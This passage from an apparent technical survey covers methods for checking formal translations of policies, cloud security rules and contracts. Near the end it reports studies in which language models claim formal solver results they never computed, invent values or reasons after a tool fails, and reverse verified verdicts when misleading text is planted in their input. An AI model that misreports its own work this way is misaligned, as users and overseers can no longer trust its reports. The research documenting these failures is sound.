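A more direct check is to compare the English description with the original text. For example, "Every meal over $50 needs a manager's approval" is clearly incomplete when compared with the policy. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested this method on 3,234 pairs of English requirements and formal statements, some deliberately mismatched. One model describes the formal statement, and another judges whether the description and the requirement guarantee the same thing. The method caught 94.5% of the mismatches in Dafny, a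 language for verified programs, and 88.4% in Lean.

The model that writes the description must not see the requirement. When Amster and colleagues showed it the requirement, the share of mismatches the method caught fell by 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points, presumably because the model described what the formula was supposed to mean.

In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs*, Habib, Zhang and Haider (2026) use a similar check for rules about who may do what in a computer system. Their earlier system, Text2NGAC, used a vote, but here a single language model fills in a form for each sentence, recording the user, action, resource and any condition. A program with fixed templates then turns each rule back into English, so this step can't hide a mistake by correcting it. In a second call, the model receives the English rule, the original sentence and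 the two sentences before it, and judges whether the original states the rule.

The check caught 94.6% of 650 errors that Habib and colleagues inserted. The rate varied with the kind of error:

| Inserted error | Caught |
|---|---|
| Wrong action | 86.7% |
| Resource too broad | 90.8% |
| Wrong user | 95.0% |
| Wrong resource | 98.3% |
| Permission and prohibition swapped | 100% |
| Wrong automatic response to an event | 100% |

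They also ran the check on the system's real output for 714 sentences, 31 of which they judged to contain an error. The check sent 75 sentences to a person, including 26 of the 31. Of the 639 sentences it let through, five (0.8%) had an error, compared with 4.3% of all 714. When they added a judge from another model family, the check and the judge together still missed four of the 31.

Dropped conditions are the check's main weakness. The system dropped a condition in four of the 714 sentences, and the first judge missed three of the four. None of the inserted errors was a dropped condition, so the 94.6% doesn't measure how well the check catches them. Suppose a sentence lets reviewers change their scores until a deadline, but the extracted rule omits the deadline. The rule is too weak because it would let reviewers change their scores after the deadline. The sentence still contains nearly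 everything in the rule, and the judge's possible answers cover whether the resource matches, not whether a condition is missing.

A judge also can't assess a rule the extractor never wrote. In 18 of the 31 errors, the extractor recorded a permission or duty only as a relation between two things, for example that a list belongs to the system. Simple checks for words such as "can", "must" and "is shown" found 17 of these. The checks may do less well on other documents, because one looks for the same phrases the researchers had decided to count as permissions.

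### Testing a formula on examples

*Instantiation-based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks using Language Models and Logical Solvers* (Raza and Milic-Frayling, 2025) introduces Semantic Self-Verification, a method that checks a formula much as a programmer tests code. A language model writes two concrete examples for each constraint, one that the constraint should allow and one that it should forbid. The solver then tests each example together with the formula, and should return SAT for the first and UNSAT for the second.

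With one example of each kind, whether the test catches an error depends largely on which examples the model chooses. For the meal policy, the permitted example might be a $70 lunch with a client and no approval. A formula without the client exception makes this example UNSAT, so the test catches the error. But the model could instead choose a $40 lunch, which satisfies the faulty formula too. Only an example at exactly $50 distinguishes "over $50" from "at least $50".

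Raza and Milic-Frayling tested the method on five sets of multiple-choice logic problems. With GPT-4, the share of answers it verified ranged from 21.7% on law school admission questions to 75.2% on a set of artificial puzzles. Every verified answer was correct once they had fixed some mistakes in the answer keys. Repeated attempts did not let wrong answers through in this test, even though the system could try up to four randomness settings and repair a formula at each one.

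With the weaker GPT-3.5, five wrong answers passed. The errors behind them show what the method can miss:

- In two cases the examples did not cover the mistake. One formula treated "nice" and "kind" as the same property, and no example had someone who was only one of them.
- In one case the formula and the example contained the same mistake. Both turned "Fiona is quiet" into "Fiona is not quiet".
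- In two cases the model had added a constraint that was not in the problem.

A missing constraint can also go undetected, because the model writes examples only for the constraints it has extracted.

The perfect score with GPT-4 may not carry over to policies. The method accepts a program only if it gives exactly one answer to the multiple-choice question. This catches many wrong constraints, which often leave several answers or none, but a policy check has no such safeguard. The score is also based only on the answers, so it doesn't measure whether the formulas were correct.

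A failed test is more informative than a failed roundtrip. Raza and Milic-Frayling examined a sample of failed tests and found that the formulas were wrong in about 77% of cases, while the example alone caused the failure in only 10%.

### Deriving the possible readings by fixed rules

All the checks so far rely on a language model at some point, so the model that checks a formula may repeat the mistake of the one that wrote it. FOL-Proof avoids this by using a grammar of English that linguists wrote by hand. The grammar lists the possible readings of a sentence, and fixed rules turn each reading into a formula. "Every student read a book", for example, can mean that each student read some book or that they all read the same one. The solver then compares the language model's formula with each reading. There are four possible verdicts:

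| Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Certified | The formula is equivalent to one of the readings |
| Not derivable | The search was complete and no supported reading matched |
| Abstain | The system could not reach a conclusion |
| Invalid candidate | The formula is malformed |

A formula with a dropped condition will normally match none of the readings, so FOL-Proof can catch an error that the roundtrip misses. Clark and Katz report that it rejected all of the nearly 50,000 wrong formulas they made by inserting single errors.

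These tests favoured the system, however. The sentences came from artificial benchmarks with simple grammar, and Clark and Katz had used a language model to help adapt the fixed rules to each benchmark's conventions. On one benchmark, FOL-Proof abstained on 22% of the correct formulas, and the test with inserted errors left those sentences out.

FOL-Proof can also certify a reading that the writer didn't intend. This happened 42 times on one benchmark with sentences of the form "As are not B". People usually take such a sentence to mean that no A is B, but the grammar also allows "not every A is B". In a refund policy, "Contractors are not eligible" could become a rule meaning only that at least one contractor is ineligible. Clark and Katz suggest treating such cases as genuinely ambiguous, but a company that has to decide on a refund needs the intended reading.

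The same risk applies to repair. When Clark and Katz showed a language model the closest readings, it turned 62.6% of 500 rejected formulas into certified ones within three attempts, compared with 4.8% when they only told it to try again. A formula still has to match a reading derived independently of the model to pass, so retrying weakens this check less than it weakens a roundtrip. But the model may pick the wrong reading from those it is shown.

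The biggest obstacle to using FOL-Proof on real policies is the limited range of English it supports. It doesn't handle "must" and "may" when they express duty and permission, most expressions of time, or arithmetic, so it would have to abstain on "no meal may exceed $200". The more sentences a question depends on, the more likely FOL-Proof is to abstain on at least one of them. Clark and Katz had a reasoning program answer a question only if FOL-Proof had certified every sentence involved. All of its answers were correct, but it answered only 25.5% to 70.2% of the questions, depending on the benchmark.

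## Cloud security rules: choosing a formula that errs on the safe side

Roundtrips, back-translations and hand-written grammars are all meant to show that a formula means the same as the text. In November 2026, Acar and Goldweber, working at Amazon Web Services (AWS), set the easier goal of a formula that may differ from the text, but only in ways that can't cause the kind of mistake that would do harm in its intended use. They tested the idea on rules for cloud infrastructure. Engineers describe the servers, storage and permissions they want in a file called a template, and a solver can check the template against security rules before AWS sets anything up.

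### Enforcing a rule and relying on it

A formula that a company enforces may be stricter than the rule, but it must be *sufficient*, meaning that every configuration that satisfies it also satisfies the rule. A formula that a customer relies on, for example by assuming that a supplier follows the rule, may be looser, but it must be *necessary*, meaning that every configuration that satisfies the rule also satisfies the formula.

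A sufficient formula therefore guards against wrongly letting a template through when the solver returns SAT, and a necessary formula guards against wrongly certifying a claim when it returns UNSAT.

A company that uses the same policy model to block an agent's actions, as Amazon's Greenlight does, and to certify a chatbot's claims would need either an exact translation of each rule or two formulas for it.

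The best sufficient formula is the weakest one, since it blocks the fewest permitted configurations. Doherty, Łukaszewicz and Szałas (2001), in *Computing Strongest Necessary and Weakest Sufficient Conditions of First-Order Formulas*, define this weakest sufficient condition and its counterpart, the strongest necessary condition, building on earlier work by Lin. In one of their examples, everything with wheels can move and every car has wheels. "Everything is a car" is then sufficient for "everything can move", but "everything has wheels" is weaker and still sufficient. Doherty and colleagues can compute such conditions because they start from a formula. A security rule is an English sentence, so Acar and Goldweber have a language model write several candidate formulas and then search these for the best ones.

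### Four readings of one sentence

Their main example is the rule "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated." It doesn't say what counts as authentication, and a language model might offer four answers:

| Candidate | What every request to the payment service must have |
|---|---|
| Token | Mutual TLS and a signed token that permits payments |
| Address | Mutual TLS and an IP address on an approved list |
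| TLS | Mutual TLS |
| Credential | A valid key, token or certificate of any kind |

Mutual TLS is a protocol in which the client and the server each prove their identity with a certificate.

The solver checks which candidates entail which and puts them in order of strength:

Token → TLS → Credential

Address → TLS

TLS entails Credential because a certificate counts as a valid credential. Neither Token nor Address entails the other, because each requires something the other doesn't. Acar and Goldweber call the result an Entailment Graph. Each node is a group of equivalent candidates, and an edge runs from each stronger candidate to every weaker one it entails. No language model takes part in ordering the candidates, so the order is as reliable as the solver.

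The solver can't decide how the candidates relate to the English sentence, so the system asks a language model, called the judge here. The judge also receives a context, background information that helps settle what the sentence means. In the first version of the example, the context is that the service handles card payments, runs on an open network where no list of approved addresses covers all legitimate traffic, and must comply with PCI-DSS, a security standard for card data that is assumed in the example to require proof of permission to make payments.

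### Searching down for a formula to enforce

The downward search starts from the strongest candidates and tries to weaken them one edge at a time. Suppose S is a candidate that has already passed and W is a weaker one. The configurations that W allows and S doesn't are called the co-residual of the edge:

co-residual = W and not S

The judge has to say whether every configuration in the co-residual still satisfies the rule, given the context. As a formula, the question is whether the following entailment holds:

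(W and not S) and context entails the rule

That settles whether W as a whole is sufficient, because every configuration that W allows either satisfies S, which has already passed, or belongs to the co-residual.

In the payment example, the solver finds that Address contradicts the context because some legitimate requests come from addresses that aren't on the list, so the search drops Address. The search then tries to move from Token to TLS. The co-residual contains the configurations in which every request uses mutual TLS but at least one has no payment token. The judge finds that these don't satisfy the rule, because the standard requires proof of permission. The direct edge from Token to Credential fails for the same reason, so the search stops at Token.

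The candidates where the search stops form the *sufficient frontier*. They are the weakest candidates in the pool that, together with the context, entail the rule. If there are several, a configuration may satisfy any of them, so the system joins them with "or":

lower bound = c₁ or c₂ or …

### Searching up for a formula to rely on

The upward search starts from the weakest candidates and tries to strengthen them. The *residual* of an edge is what has to be added to the weaker candidate to get the stronger one:

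residual = W → S

This time, the judge has to say whether the rule guarantees that extra content:

the rule and context entails (W → S)

In the example, the judge accepts that the rule guarantees Credential, then that it guarantees mutual TLS, and finally that it guarantees the token. It doesn't accept the list of addresses. The search therefore stops at Token too. The candidates it ends with form the *necessary frontier*, the strongest candidates that the rule and the context entail. A customer may rely on all of them, so the system joins them with "and":

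upper bound = d₁ and d₂ and …

Both searches end at Token, so the context determines the rule's meaning if the judge answered correctly. One answer is doubtful because the context mentions PCI-DSS and proof of permission but not mutual TLS, so the judge had to rely on its own knowledge of PCI-DSS for that requirement. If that answer is wrong, a customer would rely on certificates that the provider never promised.

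### What remains ambiguous

The two frontiers don't always coincide. In another version of the example, the only context is that regulations require at least two independent layers of protection. Token and Address each provide two layers, so both are sufficient. Neither can be weakened to TLS, which provides only one, so Token and Address form the sufficient frontier. The judge accepts that the rule guarantees mutual TLS, but not that it guarantees a token or a list of addresses in particular, so the necessary frontier is TLS.

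The *ambiguity residue* describes the configurations on which the candidates leave the rule undecided. They satisfy the upper bound, so nothing shows that they break the rule, but they don't satisfy the lower bound, so nothing shows that they comply:

residue = upper bound and not lower bound and context

Here the residue consists of configurations in which every request uses mutual TLS, at least one request has no token, and at least one comes from an address outside the list. The rule's author would need to clarify whether the second layer has to be a token or an approved address, or whether any independent layer would do.

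The residue also contains a less obvious case, a service where half of the requests carry a token and the other half come from approved addresses. Every request has two layers, but the configuration satisfies neither Token nor Address, because each formula requires the same second layer for all requests. Enforcing the lower bound would block this service, even though it seems to comply with the rule.

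Together, the two bounds sort configurations whose details are all known into three groups. A configuration that satisfies the lower bound complies with the rule, one that fails the upper bound breaks it, and a person should review anything in between. Voting among translations can't identify this middle group, because it produces a single formula that gives a yes or no even where the rule is unclear.

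### What the theorem guarantees

Acar and Goldweber prove that the selection is safe if every entailment the judge accepts holds for a faithful reading of the rule and its context. Safe means that every formula in the sufficient frontier entails the rule in that context, and that the rule entails every formula in the necessary frontier.

The theorem holds for any set of candidates, even if all of them are poor translations, because the graph also contains the formula "False", which no configuration satisfies. "False" is trivially sufficient, so the downward search can start there, and each accepted step leads to another sufficient formula. If no candidate is sufficient, a majority vote would still pick one, but this search stays at "False", and the system should report that it found no usable formula.

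The judge can wrongly reject an edge or wrongly accept one, and only the second mistake is dangerous. After a wrong rejection, the downward search stops too early and returns a stricter formula than needed, which is still sufficient. The upward search returns a looser formula, which the rule still guarantees. After a wrong acceptance, the search moves to a formula that admits a violation. Every later step on that path weakens the formula further, so no later answer can repair the mistake. The system therefore asks the judge each question five times and follows an edge only if most of the answers are yes.

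Acar and Goldweber checked their proofs in Lean, including the proof that both searches end and return the right frontiers regardless of the order in which they visit the candidates. The solver compares the candidates with each other, but the judge's answers about the English sentence are still a model's opinion. So is the context, which a language model compiled from AWS's technical documentation. If the context leaves out an important fact, the judge and the model that writes the candidates will both work without it.

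### Twenty rules with disputed translations

The main experiment used 64 rules covering 20 types of AWS resources. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten candidates for each rule and also served as the judge. To find out what each rule really permits, Acar and Goldweber deployed both compliant and noncompliant templates. For 44 rules, all candidates were equivalent, so every selection method gave the same result. An expert assessed the selections for the other 20 rules.

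The graph was compared with three other methods. Majority vote groups equivalent candidates and picks one from the largest group. Universal Self-Consistency shows a language model all the candidates and asks for the most consistent one. *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation* (Chen, Aksitov and colleagues, 2023) designed it for answers such as summaries, where a program can't easily tell whether two answers match. On school mathematics problems, one model scored 90.2% with it and 90.4% with an ordinary majority vote. The third method used the same judge without the graph. It had the judge check separately whether each candidate formula was sufficient for the rule, then returned the weakest one that passed.

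| Method | Matches the expert's formula | Safe but too strict | Unsafe | Rejects every candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment Graph | 18 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Majority vote | 8 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Universal Self-Consistency | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Same judge without the graph | 6 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

Majority vote chose an unsafe formula in 25% of cases, and Universal Self-Consistency did so in 10%. Without the graph, the judge chose an unsafe formula in 25% of cases and rejected every candidate in another 30%, even though the right formula was among them.

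One of the rules shows how a majority can choose the weaker reading. It requires all methods in a stage of Amazon's API Gateway, a service that receives requests for other programs, to have logging enabled. Four of the ten candidate formulas required only this, while three others also required the stage to have at least one method. A stage with no methods therefore satisfies the first formula but not the second. Majority vote chose the first. In the graph, the judge refused to weaken the second formula to the first, because nothing in the context suggested that an empty stage was acceptable. Acar and Goldweber consider a stage with no logging configured a violation, so the stricter formula was correct.

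A formula can also be sufficient for a sentence but too weak for the rule behind it. AWS documents a closely matching rule, *api-gw-execution-logging-enabled*, which also requires the logging level to be ERROR or INFO. The sentence that Acar and Goldweber formalised doesn't mention levels, so that condition would have to come from the context.

Twenty cases are too few to rank all the methods. Finding no errors in 20 is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 14%, as in the Ryanair test. If the graph and Universal Self-Consistency were equally likely to fail, there would be a one-in-four chance that both observed failures came from Universal Self-Consistency. The evidence against majority vote is stronger, since the same assumption gives only about a 3% chance that all five failures would come from it. But majority vote, unlike the other methods, doesn't use the context, so it may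 have done worse partly because it had less information. The comparison with the judge alone is the most informative because the model and the context were the same. The graph found the expert's formula 18 times, compared with six for the judge alone.

### Starting points that nobody checked

The software matches the proof except that it skips the first step. The proof starts from "False", so it must first establish that a candidate is sufficient. The software starts the downward search from the strongest candidates and assumes that they are sufficient.

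The assumption failed in a larger test. Acar and Goldweber made two altered versions of each of the 64 rules and asked for ten deliberately different candidates per rule, this time without background context. The candidates disagreed for 152 statements. A language model reviewed the formulas selected by the graph and flagged 13 as suspect, which Acar and Goldweber then inspected by hand. In three cases, the judge had wrongly accepted an edge. In the other ten, no candidate was sufficient, and the software returned a formula that was too weak.

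Acar and Goldweber count those ten cases as abstentions, because a search that followed the proof would have reported that it found nothing. By that count, the method was safe in up to 149 of 152 cases, or 98.0%. But the software did not abstain, and the formulas it returned were safe in at most 139 cases, or 91.4%. Both figures are upper limits because nobody inspected the 139 selections that the reviewing model, again Claude Opus 4.6, had passed.

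Adding the missing check would probably leave some rules without a formula. To establish that a starting candidate is sufficient, the judge has to compare the whole formula with the rule, as it did in the test without the graph. In that test, it rejected every candidate for six of the 20 rules. If it gave the same answers at the start of a search, the graph would return nothing for those six.

Unchecked starting points also limit the graph's ability to correct errors that formulas share. The judge is asked only about the difference between the two formulas at an edge, so it never considers a mistake that both contain. Acar and Goldweber print one complete exchange with the judge that seems to show this. The rule requires a virtual server with a certain network option to run on Amazon's Nitro hardware and in a subnet that supports IPv6, the newer internet protocol. According to the judge's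 description, the stronger formula requires the template to name a server type and a subnet, and the weaker one drops both requirements. The judge correctly refused to weaken the formula, but the stronger formula stayed in the sufficient frontier even though, as described, it accepts any server type, including those without Nitro hardware.

The problem is most serious when all the candidates agree, as they did for 44 of the 64 rules. The graph then has a single candidate, and the software accepts it without having the judge check whether it is sufficient. This is ordinary consensus, which cannot catch an error that every translation shares. Acar and Goldweber report no accuracy figures for these 44 rules.

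### How often the judge is right

Because safety depends on the entailments the judge accepts, Acar and Goldweber tried to check those independently. For the 20 disputed rules, they used the expert's formula in place of the English sentence and had a solver test all 30 entailments the judge had accepted. Twenty-two held, one was wrong, and the solver couldn't settle the other seven because they depended on facts nobody had formalised, such as which server types use Nitro hardware.

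The judge was therefore right in 22 of 23 decided cases, or 96%. Its one wrong answer was on a rule about encryption keys. It analyzed one function at a time and missed a configuration with two functions, the second of which had no permissions. The mistake did not affect the system's final choice of formula.

With only 23 cases, the true share of wrong acceptances could be as high as about 19%. Errors also add up along a path. If one accepted step in 23 is wrong and the errors are independent, a search that takes five steps goes wrong with probability:

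1 − (22/23)⁵ ≈ 20%

The searches in this experiment were short, with about one accepted downward step per rule. Searching a pool with many more grades of strength would require more correct answers in a row.

The judge's three confirmed mistakes in the larger test came from missing background knowledge. Two concerned the original and altered versions of a rule about encrypting data sent to a storage service. The rule requires a setting to be "ENABLED", but the judge accepted a formula that also allowed "enabled" in lower case, which doesn't turn encryption on. In the third case, a rule about code included directly in a template contained the note "Node.js and Python only". The judge took this to mean that the rule didn't apply to other languages, but AWS doesn't allow such code in other languages. Acar and Goldweber expect that giving the judge AWS's lists of permitted values would prevent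 all three mistakes, but they haven't tested this.

Evidence from mathematics suggests that the same model is much less reliable when it judges whole formulas. In *Beyond LLM Judge*, Mei and Douglas (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 pairs of mathematical statements and Lean translations from three collections and asked whether each translation was faithful. Across these collections, it accepted 22% to 25% of the wrong translations, and 9% to 31% of the translations it accepted were wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 accepted 9% to 13% of the wrong translations. In *ProofPatch* (2026), another model judge missed about one in eight unfaithful Lean statements.

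These judges had to decide whether two statements matched exactly, which is harder than deciding whether a small set of extra configurations is acceptable. The difference fits Acar and Goldweber's argument that narrow questions get better answers. Similarly, when Mei and Douglas had Claude judge 16 pairs per request instead of one, it accepted more wrong translations in all three collections. But nobody has measured how often a judge wrongly accepts an edge in a large and varied set of policies, and the guarantee depends on that rate.

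### How usable a strict formula is

Safety alone is easy to achieve, because enforcing the formula "false" is perfectly safe and blocks every deployment. Acar and Goldweber illustrate this with the 152 statements by checking whether each method's formula was at least as strong as the graph's own selection, a test the graph passes by definition. Majority vote failed in 23.7% of cases and Universal Self-Consistency in 22.4%, while joining all the candidates with "and" passed every time.

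A useful method therefore also has to avoid unnecessary strictness. In the smaller experiment, only two of the 20 formulas chosen using the graph were too strict, compared with seven for majority vote and eight for Universal Self-Consistency. Nobody measured strictness in the larger experiment.

The harm an over-strict formula does depends on the rule. On a trusted internal network, enforcing Token would lock out a program that identifies itself with an ordinary key, although the rule permits it. The program's owner will notice and can ask for a correction, whereas a rule that is too weak may go unnoticed until somebody exploits it. For security settings, a few blocked deployments are usually an acceptable trade-off. For a refund or an insurance claim, wrongly refusing a customer also does harm, so neither a stricter nor a weaker formula is safe for everyone involved.

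Cloud rules are also well suited to this approach. AWS publishes a precise list of the settings for each type of resource, so all the candidate formulas share a vocabulary. Deploying a template can show what a rule permits in practice, and most rules fit in one or two sentences. A refund policy has none of these advantages, and its exceptions may be in another section.

The safe direction can even change within a single rule. Suppose a company also requires every authenticated request to be logged. If it defines "authenticated" as strictly as Token does, a request with only an ordinary key does not count as authenticated and need not be logged. The definition that was safe for the first rule makes this one too weak. The same problem arises with any promise that applies only under a condition. For the whole promise to err on the strict side, its condition must err on the broad side and its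 promised result on the strict side. Acar and Goldweber warn that running their search on the two parts separately is not sound, and they leave such promises to future work.

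## Confidentiality agreements: what strict logic leaves out of a contract

AWS's technical documentation often supplies what a sentence in a cloud rule leaves out. Contracts have no such documentation, and readers fill the gaps with unwritten assumptions. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to those assumptions when a solver has to decide what follows from a non-disclosure agreement, a contract in which a company promises to protect another's confidential information.

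Koreeda and Manning (2021), in *ContractNLI*, collected 607 real confidentiality agreements and compared each with the same 17 statements, such as that the recipient may share some of the information with its employees. They labeled each pair by whether the agreement entails the statement, contradicts it or doesn't mention it. A computational linguist made the final decisions with help from crowd workers, so the labels reflect an informed reader's judgment rather than a lawyer's opinion.

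### Relabelling by strict entailment

Wang and colleagues re-annotated 400 examples by hand, using the solver's test for entailment. A clause P entails a statement H if "P and not H" is UNSAT, and contradicts it if "P and H" is UNSAT. Everything else is neutral. That includes statements on a topic the clause doesn't touch, but also statements that the clause supports only with the help of an extra assumption. The new definition changed 109 labels:

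| Original label | Strict label | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Entailed | Neutral | 71 |
| Contradicted | Neutral | 18 |
| Neutral | Entailed | 14 |
| Neutral | Contradicted | 4 |
| Entailed | Contradicted | 1 |
| Contradicted | Entailed | 1 |

That is 27% of the 400 examples. The paper's totals for the three labels add up to 500, however, which would make it 22%.

One of the neutral examples has a clause that lets the recipient use the information "solely for the purpose for which it was disclosed". The statement is that the recipient may not use it for any purpose other than those stated in the agreement. Most readers would probably accept that the clause guarantees this. Written as formulas, with x standing for any purpose, the two are:

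P: use(x) → disclosed(x)

H: use(x) → stated(x)

Here *use(x)* means that the recipient uses the information for purpose x, *disclosed(x)* that the other company disclosed it for that purpose, and *stated(x)* that the agreement names the purpose. The solver looks for a situation in which P is true and H is false, and it finds one. Suppose the agreement names only a possible merger, but a manager later sends over a customer list so that the recipient can quote a price for deliveries. Using the list for the quote obeys the clause and violates the statement. P and H can also be true together, so the label is neutral. One more assumption closes the gap:

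A: disclosed(x) → stated(x)

With A added to P, no counterexample is left and the solver returns UNSAT.

Assumption A may well be written elsewhere in the agreement, for instance in an opening section that defines the purpose. Koreeda and Manning judged each statement against the whole agreement, while Wang and colleagues told their annotators to rely on the given clause alone. In the sample Koreeda and Manning analysed, the evidence for a label was spread over separate passages in 28% of cases, and in 7% an exception in a different passage modified a general rule. Some of the 89 changes to neutral may therefore come from reading a clause in isolation. Wang and colleagues don't separate these cases from those in which the assumption appears nowhere in the contract. An extractor that works passage by passage would have the same difficulty with both kinds of case.

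How strict the logic should be is also debatable. Another clause covers all information "regardless of the way or form" in which a party discloses or records it. Wang and colleagues label the statement that confidential information may include spoken information as neutral, because the clause doesn't list speech as a form of disclosure. Yet in one of their examples of entailment, they treat the "Recipient" in the clause and the "Receiving Party" in the statement as the same company without any further assumption. Inferring that the first clause covers speech and equating these two terms both rely on the ordinary meaning of words. A solver can't determine which of these steps is permissible, because it has no information about what words mean beyond the formulas it receives.

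### How often trained readers agree

Two annotators labelled the examples independently and agreed on 81.0% of them. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, so Wang and colleagues also report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Their value of 0.627 implies that the annotators would have agreed on about 49% of the examples by chance. Most disagreements were about whether a statement was entailed or neutral, which usually depends on whether the reader has added an assumption. A logician settled each disputed case.

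This limits what any accuracy figure for the task can mean. If the logician always chose one of the two annotators' labels, the annotators matched the final label about 90% of the time on average. A system that scores 90% would then be as accurate as a trained person following the written guidelines, and it would make little sense to ask whether one that scores 93% translates contracts better.

Agreement on whole formulas is even rarer. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs*, which describes a 2025 project, also recounts an earlier experiment in which three experienced coders separately encoded the same provisions of the Australian Copyright Act. They produced no identical rules, and only 3% of their rules matched in meaning. After they agreed on a common set of terms, 10% to 30% of the rules matched exactly and 26% to 53% matched in meaning.

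These results make it hard to argue that a legal provision has a single correct translation that every competent extractor should find. They also complicate the case for relying on consensus among models. If three language models agree on the formula for a provision far more often than three experienced people do, the provision's wording can't fully explain their agreement. The models may share a habit of resolving doubts in the same way.

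### Three ways to reach an answer

Wang and colleagues added 210 examples, for a total of 610, by rewriting statements so that they no longer needed the missing assumption. They gave five models the same task using three methods. In direct classification, the model read the clause and the statement and chose a label. In the other two methods, it first picked out the relevant parts of the clause, settled on common terms and wrote both texts as formulas. The model then worked out the label from the formulas in one method, and Z3 did so in the other.

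| Model | Direct classification | Model reasons over its formulas | Z3 runs the formulas | No usable solver code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 83.0% | 74.5% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 64.2% | 45.3% | 23.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 65.3% | 60.3% | 6.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 69.1% | 48.3% | 15.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 58.6% | 42.1% | 28.7% |

The solver route beat direct classification only with Claude. It scored lower with the other four models, and with DeepSeek and Llama it fell below 48%, the score from always choosing the most common label.

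Part of this gap is unrelated to meaning, because the accuracy figures count unusable code as a wrong answer. Excluding those examples raises the solver route's accuracy to about 59% for DeepSeek, 64% for GPT-OSS and 57% for Qwen. GPT-OSS is then within two points of its score for direct classification, but DeepSeek and Qwen are still eight or nine points behind. The examples with usable code may have been easier, which would bias this comparison somewhat in favor of the solver route.

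The instructions may also have lowered the scores. Wang and colleagues asked the models to write down the assumptions that the contract's legal context supplies, but under the strict labels, a statement that needs such an assumption is neutral. A model could therefore lose points for following the instructions. When the models received these longer instructions but still answered directly, all five scored 4 to 16 percentage points lower than with the simple annotation guidelines.

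### Added assumptions and missing ones

Accuracy also treats all mistakes alike, although a user who relies on a certified claim has more to fear from some than from others. This table gives the two most important kinds as shares of all examples:

| Model | Neutral judged entailed, direct | Neutral judged entailed, Z3 | Entailed judged neutral, direct | Entailed judged neutral, Z3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
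| Claude | 20.3% | 3.9% | 2.5% | 5.4% |
| DeepSeek | 12.1% | 1.1% | 9.8% | 21.5% |
| GPT-OSS | 17.4% | 8.2% | 6.5% | 18.1% |
| Qwen | 25.9% | 12.6% | 1.3% | 14.9% |
| Llama | 30.4% | 11.3% | 4.2% | 27.3% |

When a statement follows only with an unstated assumption, models that answer directly tend to supply the assumption and label the statement entailed. The solver uses only what is in the formulas, so it returns neutral if the assumption is missing from them. Claude's figures with the solver call for some caution, because the paper's full breakdown of these errors adds up to 12% of the examples, while its reported accuracy implies errors on 25.5%.

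Judging a neutral statement to be entailed is a false approval. The solver route at least halved false approvals for every model, including those whose overall accuracy fell. DeepSeek's overall score fell by 23 points, but its false approvals of neutral statements dropped from 12.1% to 1.1%. The solver route could therefore be safer for a company that wants to know what a contract guarantees, even when it is less accurate overall. But it would leave the company's lawyers with many more statements to check, as Amazon's service does when it withholds approval from correct answers.

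The solver's remaining false approvals come from formulas that are too strong. In one case, the clause required a party to return materials on request, and the statement was that the recipient could keep some information even after returning or destroying it. The model added rules about permissions, returning materials and obligations that survive the end of the agreement, all unsupported by the clause. Because the model sees the clause and the statement together, it could even write rules that lead to an answer it has already predicted. Amazon's service avoids this risk by extracting the policy model before it receives any questions.

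### Formal results without a solver run

Wang and colleagues asked the models to reason over their own formulas and reach a label by running the solver. The models often reported that a statement was entailed or contradicted when Z3, given the same formulas, returned neutral. Wang and colleagues call this *scope laundering*, because an informal judgment passes for the result of a formal calculation. The rate ranged from 15.3% for GPT-OSS to 52.5% for Qwen. Excluding examples with no usable code, Qwen's rate was 28.6%.

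The paper doesn't say that the models had a solver they could run. If they had none, they could not have followed the instruction, and the honest response would have been to say so. The rate also measures how often the models' answers disagreed with Z3's, not how often they failed to run a solver. It would therefore include a model that tried to work through the formulas without a solver and made a mistake, but miss one that ignored the formulas and guessed the same label as Z3.

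The models often gave better answers when they departed from their formulas. All five scored higher when they reasoned over the formulas than when Z3 ran them, probably because they could still recognise what a badly written formula was supposed to mean. But the user then has a correct label with a proof that doesn't support it, and checking the formulas won't show why the claim passed.

Other studies offer more direct evidence that models misreport calculations. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) documents ten responses in which a model presented a computation as completed when it had not been run, and two experts confirmed every case. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and Paturi (2026) gave models tools that always returned something unusable. The models responded dishonestly 14.1%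 of the time, either by stating a value the tool had not supplied or by inventing a reason for declining. They never did so when the tool reported an error, but the rate rose to as much as 45.3% when the tool reported "ok" with an empty or corrupted value. A program that calls a solver should therefore return an explicit error if the code crashes or the solver times out.

This failure is easier to fix than a wrong translation, because ordinary software can run the solver and record its output. Across eight models in *Breaking the Chain* (2026), moving a calculation from the model's text to a tool nearly eliminated mismatches between intermediate results and final answers.

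The opposite mistake was less common. In 0.7% of cases for GPT-OSS and up to 4.4% for Claude, Z3 correctly found that a statement was entailed or contradicted, but the model reasoning over the same formulas missed it. Wang and colleagues call this *implicit constraint blindness* and trace it to rules in an unfamiliar logical form. For instance, "there is no purpose x for which *use(x)* is true and *disclosed(x)* is false" restates the purpose clause without the word "every", and a solver treats the two forms as equivalent.

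The third kind of failure, faulty solver code, is at least visible. The models mixed up types, wrote malformed "for every" expressions or combined SMT-LIB with Python. Wang and colleagues returned the error messages to the model up to three times. They marked code as invalid if it still failed or if the clause's own formulas contradicted each other.

### From the solver's verdict to the user's answer

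Even a correct verdict usually goes back through a language model, which explains it to the user. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*, divide the process into formalising the question, deciding it and narrating the result. A certificate can prove that the solver decided the formula correctly, but not that the explanation the user reads is accurate.

Huang and Deng verified a set of verdicts and then asked five small open models to report them. Under normal conditions the models were reliable, and only Llama 3.1 8B reversed any verdicts, in four of 240 cases. Misleading text planted in the material the models read could make them reverse the conclusion much more often, sometimes while still quoting the verdict correctly.

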